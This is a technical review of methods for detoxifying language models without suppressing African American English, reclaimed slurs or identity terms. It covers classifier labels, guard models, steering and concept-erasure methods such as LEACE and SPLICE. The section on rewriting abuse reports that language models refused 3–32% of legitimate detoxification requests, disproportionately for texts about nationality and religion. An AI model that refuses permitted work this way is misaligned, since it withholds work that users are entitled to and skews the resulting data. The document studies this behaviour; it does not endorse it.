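If the loss on AAE were largest when the labels came from the classifiers that over-flag it most, the labels would be the cause. If the loss were equal with every set of labels, including the one made by people who know the dialect, the more likely cause would be that the language model itself represents AAE and abuse along overlapping directions. If the extra loss on AAE were no larger than with random directions of equal strength, the case for selective projection would be much stronger.

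Any team that wants to include Perspective must score its texts before the service closes. After that, it would have to rely on archives such as the one Hartmann and colleagues have released, which holds Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers would need to obtain the original datasets, and some texts may no longer be available.

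## Whether other labels or a constrained projection would prevent the loss

A developer can change the source of the labels if a detoxified model loses harmless speech because of the classifier's errors. But if the language model itself represents abuse and minority speech along overlapping directions, better labels will not be enough, and the developer has to constrain the edit or repair the model afterwards. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, but nobody appears to have measured how a model detoxified by projection handles AAE or identity terms when one is applied. Most remedies could also let through more abuse aimed at the same groups.

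### Replacing Perspective

Developers who rely on Perspective need a replacement by the end of 2026, and Hartmann and colleagues find none of the candidates satisfactory. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input, so a developer could state that reclaimed slurs between friends are acceptable. But whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as toxic, and researchers may not track policies any better than they tracked Perspective's versions. For the same reason, Hartmann and colleagues want anyone who uses a general language model to judge toxicity to publish its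 settings and instructions.

A written policy helps only if the model can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested this ability in five systems across eleven languages. For each system and language, they calculated how often the system ranked a random piece of implicit hate above a random harmless look-alike, where 0.5 is chance. They compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences. The systems fell reliably short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers themselves had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

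| System | Harmless sentences flagged (English) | Implicit hate missed (English) | Ranking (English) | Ranking (Arabic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
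| Native speakers | | | 0.99 | 0.86 |

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard made far fewer false positives and false negatives than the toxicity classifier, so a developer would benefit from switching to it, though it still flagged a quarter of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard ranked the sentences slightly better but flagged more than twice as many harmless ones, because its default threshold is stricter. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the counter-speech. The two larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script.

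Choosing a classifier by its false positives alone can be misleading, as the Hindi results show. All three guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most implicit hate there, between 40% and 77%. A classifier may flag few of a community's harmless sentences only because it processes that community's language poorly. The same could be true of a dialect, although none of the test sets covers AAE separately.

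The test sentences were artificial, and the guard models are meant for checking requests to language models, not for moderating hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the argument that existing systems judge messages by their words. Two of them founded a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the third advises it.

Accurate labels would not fully prevent the loss caused by removing a probe's direction, because the probe may still use group mentions that are unnecessary for predicting toxicity. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise caution with probe-based removal when fairness matters.

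### Asking a language model to rewrite abuse

Instead of labelling texts, a developer could ask a language model to rewrite toxic ones. This would produce matched pairs cheaply, but models sometimes refuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic English texts from three datasets while preserving their meaning. The models refused between 3% and 32% of the requests, depending on the model and dataset. These figures count answers with added moral advice as refusals.

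For each kind of target c, they compared its share of the refusals with its share of the data:

R_c = (share of refusals that concern c) / (share of all texts that concern c)

A ratio above 1 means that the models refused texts about that target more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, between 1.16 and 1.30 for sexual orientation and race, and 0.81 for gender. Swearing mattered less, since only about a fifth of the refused texts in the dataset with the most refusals contained any.

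Some of this may reflect the severity of the abuse, because the refused texts had higher toxicity scores than the average text and the ratios do not adjust for that. The refusals were also labeled by another language model, Phi-4, whose labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

Refusals could damage matched pairs in two ways. If the developer discards the refusals, the pairs will contain less abuse about nationality and religion, and the resulting edit may protect national and religious groups less. If the developer doesn't notice the refusals and keeps "I can't help with that" as the non-toxic text, the group will appear only in the toxic half of the pair, an imbalance that tilts a toxic direction towards harmless mentions of the group.

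Im and colleagues avoided most refusals by translating the texts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translating the results back. On one dataset this cut the refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%. But they suspect that models often fail to recognise harmful text in Chinese and therefore refuse less. Their comparison includes toxicity scores for the texts that the model refused but not for the rewritten ones, so it doesn't show whether the rewriting removed the abuse.

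### Taking the direction from the model itself

Some methods find a toxic direction without any labelled texts. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, rely on the fact that a language model writes more abuse if its prompt begins by announcing that the text is toxic. Before generating each token, they run the model on two versions of the prompt. One starts with a statement that the following text is toxic and negative, the other with a statement that it is polite and positive. The attention component of each layer consists of several heads. For every head, the team subtracts the output under the polite prefix from the output under the toxic one:

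Δv = v_toxic − v_polite

They then run the model on the original prompt and move each head's output v in the opposite direction:

v' = v − s Δv

The strength s is larger for heads that the prefixes affect more, and for heads whose output resembles their output on the toxic prefix. Finally, the team rescales each layer's outputs to their original overall length, so that later parts of the model receive values of the usual size.

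With GPT-2 large and toxic prompts, Leong and colleagues' method lowered the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 84.2% to 62.5%. With non-toxic prompts, the chance fell from 38.2% to 17.5%. Perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2, rose from about 11–12 to 13–14. According to the automatic grader, DExperts removed more toxicity, lowering the chance to 42.2% on toxic prompts. But three graduate students who compared 50 pairs of outputs judged Leong and colleagues' output less toxic in 18.8% of cases and DExperts' in 9.4%, with ties in the rest.

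A classifier still influenced this method. The grader was trained on RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels came from Perspective, and the team chose the strength settings by balancing toxicity against fluency.

The direction depends on what the model associates with the word "toxic". Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress only the concepts the model learned to connect with the prefix during training. If web pages often call gay people or AAE offensive, the model may have learned that association too. The choice of prefixes could also add bias, since a model asked for polite text may write more formal English. After a prompt in AAE, the difference between the two runs could then include dialect as well as abuse.

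The method has one protection that a fixed direction lacks. Both runs contain the same prompt, so much of what the prompt contributes, including its dialect and any group it mentions, should cancel, leaving the difference in what the model is about to write. Leong and colleagues did not test AAE or identity terms, so it is unknown whether that difference includes harmless speech. They list the removal of valid content as a possible failure of the method.

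*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) relies even more on the model's own judgement. The model generates several texts and is asked whether each one is toxic, and the texts with the highest probability of "yes" become the negative prefixes. The language models Dorn and colleagues tested mostly ignored signs that the writer using a slur belonged to the targeted group, so a model's own answers may be no fairer to reclaimed slurs than a classifier's scores.

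### Pairs that differ only in what they do

When a method subtracts the representation of one text in a pair from that of the other, the features they share cancel, so more closely matched pairs could protect dialect and identity terms without a better classifier. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce ParaTox, a set of aligned toxic and non-toxic sentences for controlled comparisons. They also compute a separate steering vector for each input, and report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than earlier methods.

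Aligned sentences can differ in something that needs protection. If the non-toxic version of a sentence drops a slur, the difference between the two versions includes the slur, and so includes its friendly use. Sabadin and colleagues recommend test sentences that keep the surface of the text as similar as possible and change only its function. In HateCheck, the same racial slur dehumanises someone in one sentence and expresses love for friends in another. A direction computed from such pairs would represent hostility more than the slur itself.

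Pairs like these provide less protection. Because the slur appears in both sentences, the edit would leave the model able to write it, and would reduce abuse only if the model represents hostility separately from the slur. Wording also can't capture every difference. In another of Sabadin and colleagues' examples, an unknown adult and an older sibling each tell a child not to mention their chats to their mother. The messages are identical, so a model given only the message computes the same activations for both, and their difference is zero. To separate them, the writer of the pair would have to add text that identifies the speaker.

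The number of pairs may be a smaller obstacle. ProFS reduced GPT-2's toxicity substantially with only 50 pairs, so people who know a dialect could plausibly write and check a complete set by hand. They would need to match the dialect within every pair, since ProFS can find a separate direction for dialect if it differs within some of them. Even perfectly matched pairs would not prevent the loss where the directions for abuse and for a group overlap.

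### Erasing toxicity while protecting a chosen feature

When the directions overlap, a developer can build the protection into the edit. *OrthoEraser* describes a simple way to do this. Let d be the direction to remove and Q a matrix whose columns are unit vectors, at right angles to one another, that span the protected subspace. *OrthoEraser* (2026) replaces d with

d* = (I − QQᵀ)d

This removes the part of d that lies in the protected subspace, so subtracting any multiple of d* from an activation leaves the activation's component in that subspace unchanged.

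In the earlier example, where toxic texts mentioned a group more often than their partners did, the average difference was (1, 0.3), with abuse as the first coordinate and the group mention as the second. Protecting the mention turns this into (1, 0), which is pure abuse. Projecting out this adjusted direction still removes all of abuse because the two features are at right angles. If their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the projection would leave 9% of abuse's squared length, and at 0.6 it would leave 36%.

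Other methods start from a stricter definition of removal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call activations "linearly guarded" if no linear classifier can predict a label from them better than by giving the same answer every time. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. If X is an activation, centred so that its average is zero, and Z is the toxicity label, LEACE finds the matrix P that minimises

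E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

To apply LEACE, a developer rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text, and then reverses the rescaling. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE for activations that already vary equally in every direction. Real activations do not, so an ordinary projection usually changes them more than necessary.

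A small average change does not guarantee that any particular feature survives. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second condition. Let Σ_xz be the covariance between the activations and the label to erase, and Σ_xy the covariance with a label to protect. For a yes-or-no label, the covariance points along the difference between the two average activations. Their method, SPLICE, finds the smallest change for which

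PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

If Σ_xz points along (1, 0.3) and the protected direction is (0, 1), the matrix [[0, 0], [−0.3, 1]] meets both conditions. It leaves a harmless mention, (0, 1), unchanged. It maps pure abuse, (1, 0), to (0, −0.3), so 9% of the squared length remains, pointing away from the group mention. Ordinary projection along (1, 0.3) leaves 8% of the squared length of the abuse vector but also removes 8% of that of the harmless mention.

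The leftover component reflects a conflict that no choice of matrix can avoid. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a general version of it, which one can apply to toxicity and dialect. Suppose an edit makes toxic and harmless texts identical on average within AAE, and also within other English. Let m₁ be the resulting average activation for AAE and m₀ the average for other English. If AAE makes up a share π₁ of the toxic texts and π₀ of the harmless ones, the average toxic activation still differs from the average harmless one by

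(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

With 40% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless texts in AAE, the difference is 0.3(m₁ − m₀). It disappears only if the shares are equal or the edit erases the average difference between the dialects.

LEACE and SPLICE both require the overall difference to be zero. When toxicity labels correlate with AAE, LEACE may therefore remove some of the dialect. SPLICE keeps the dialect but leaves a trace of toxicity among texts in the same dialect, so AAE speakers might lose some protection from abuse in AAE.

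He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises toxic and harmless averages only within each group. In the example, it would remove (1, 0) and leave the mention alone. A classifier could still guess toxicity from the dialect, but that guess would rely on the imbalance in the data, not on abuse. The developer needs texts labelled for both toxicity and dialect to fit the projection, but can then apply it to every text without knowing which dialect a user writes in. Choosing training texts so that AAE makes up the same share of the toxic and the harmless ones would also remove the conflict.

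The evidence for these methods comes mostly from other tasks. He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where the task was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and it hid the tube within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. Holstege and colleagues used toxicity data, but they erased a text's language and preserved its toxicity. SPLICE beat LEACE as language and toxicity became more closely linked.

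Their test on language models is closer to detoxification. They tried to stop Llama models from guessing a worker's gender from stereotypes about a profession, while preserving factual cues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 19.02. SPLICE changed these figures to 0.82 and 13.43, and LEACE changed them to 0.88 and 7.68. SPLICE keeps a covariance constant in the activations, but this does not keep the model's behaviour constant. It preserved more of the factual effect than LEACE in Llama 3 8B, but not all of it, and in Llama 2 7B it raised the factual effect from 15.71 to 24.27.

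Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer. They report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, where ProFS begins its edits. They also note that preserving the covariance can distort the activations. The distortion grows as the erased and protected directions get closer. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, some activations in the plane of the two directions would grow to 2.3 times their original length. If the directions coincide, no solution exists.

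The guarantees also cover only linear classifiers and the data used for fitting. A language model is not linear, so its later layers might still recover the information about abuse. Nobody appears to have measured how much toxic text a model generates after an edit that protects dialect.

A constrained projection can protect only what the developer has labelled. Blodgett's statistical model could label AAE in tweets, but it is unreliable on web pages. For reclaimed slurs, labelling the word itself would also protect abusive uses, so people who know the community would have to label each use.

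### Steering back towards AAE

A developer could also detoxify a model first and then try to restore what it lost. The study *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* shows that steering can make six current models more willing to continue a text in AAE, although none had undergone a detoxifying edit. To choose the layers, the team added noise to the vectors for distinctive AAE words in the prompt. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and picked the four layers where this did most to shift the model towards AAE. At each of these layers l, they changed the activation h to

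h' = h + βw_l v_l

where v_l is the direction from standard English to AAE, w_l gives more weight to layers with a larger effect, and β sets the overall strength.

Steering raised the rate at which the models chose the AAE continuation of an AAE text from 30–44% to 50–66%, a larger gain than the team achieved with instructions or fine-tuning. Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which were which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They also found the steered text exaggerated less often (5.1% against 35.2%).

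Phi-4's perplexity on AAE fell from 123.9 to 107.4, which is still almost four times its perplexity on standard English (27.9). The direction does not help with identity terms or with reclaimed slurs in other varieties of English.

Steering may be less effective after projection. If projection has made two activations identical, adding the same vector to both leaves them identical, so steering could make AAE more likely in general but could not restore distinctions within it. Steering could also undo some of the detoxification. If the dialect and toxic directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, every unit added along the dialect direction puts back 0.3 units along the toxic one. A developer would therefore have to measure abuse again after steering. They would also have to decide when to steer, since many AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate them. The study recommends consulting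 the communities affected and paying attention to users' consent.

### Letting communities define toxicity

All of these remedies still require someone to decide what counts as abuse. Hartmann and colleagues propose that researchers define toxicity together with the communities it affects, through an open and documented process. They don't expect consensus, and want the labels to record how different groups of raters disagreed and a classifier's score to reflect how many people would find a text toxic. They also want the score to account for who is speaking and to whom, so that it can separate reclaimed slurs and counter-speech from attacks.

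A score can reflect disagreement more easily than a projection can, because projection removes a direction completely or not at all. A developer could, however, give less weight to pairs whose toxicity people dispute. In the earlier example, 20% of the pairs contrasted a harmless tweet in AAE with the same message in WAE, and dialect contributed 20% of the total squared difference. Suppose that 90% of raters from the community call the abusive texts abusive, but only 10% call the AAE tweets abusive. Weighting each pair by the share of raters who call its text abusive would cut dialect's contribution to under 3%. Dialect would then be less likely to stand out from the noise, though a developer who always removes ten directions might still remove it.

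Community labels might not be more lenient. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White raters in how offensive they found AAE, and Dorn and colleagues' annotators disagreed about which slurs their communities had reclaimed. A community might also prefer to lose some harmless speech if that meant less abuse. Sabadin and colleagues recommend treating any fix for false positives as unfinished until someone has measured how it affects the same community's protection from abuse.

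Such measurements need a lot of labelled text. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 200 test sentences per dialect to reliably detect that a classifier errs 20% of the time in one dialect and 10% in the others, and about 800 if the higher rate is 15%. Researchers need separate sets of that size for false alarms and for missed abuse.

Hartmann and colleagues identify privacy and money as the main obstacles. Recording who wrote a text, whom it targeted and who rated it creates personal data about the people whom exposure could harm most. Hartmann and colleagues left the texts out of their archive of Perspective scores, but that would not work for a classifier that needs the context. Funding is difficult because slurs and dialects keep changing, so the labels need regular revision, and research grants usually end too soon to pay for it. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate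 the cost. They suggest that professional associations set up a permanent working group with its own funding, and point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.
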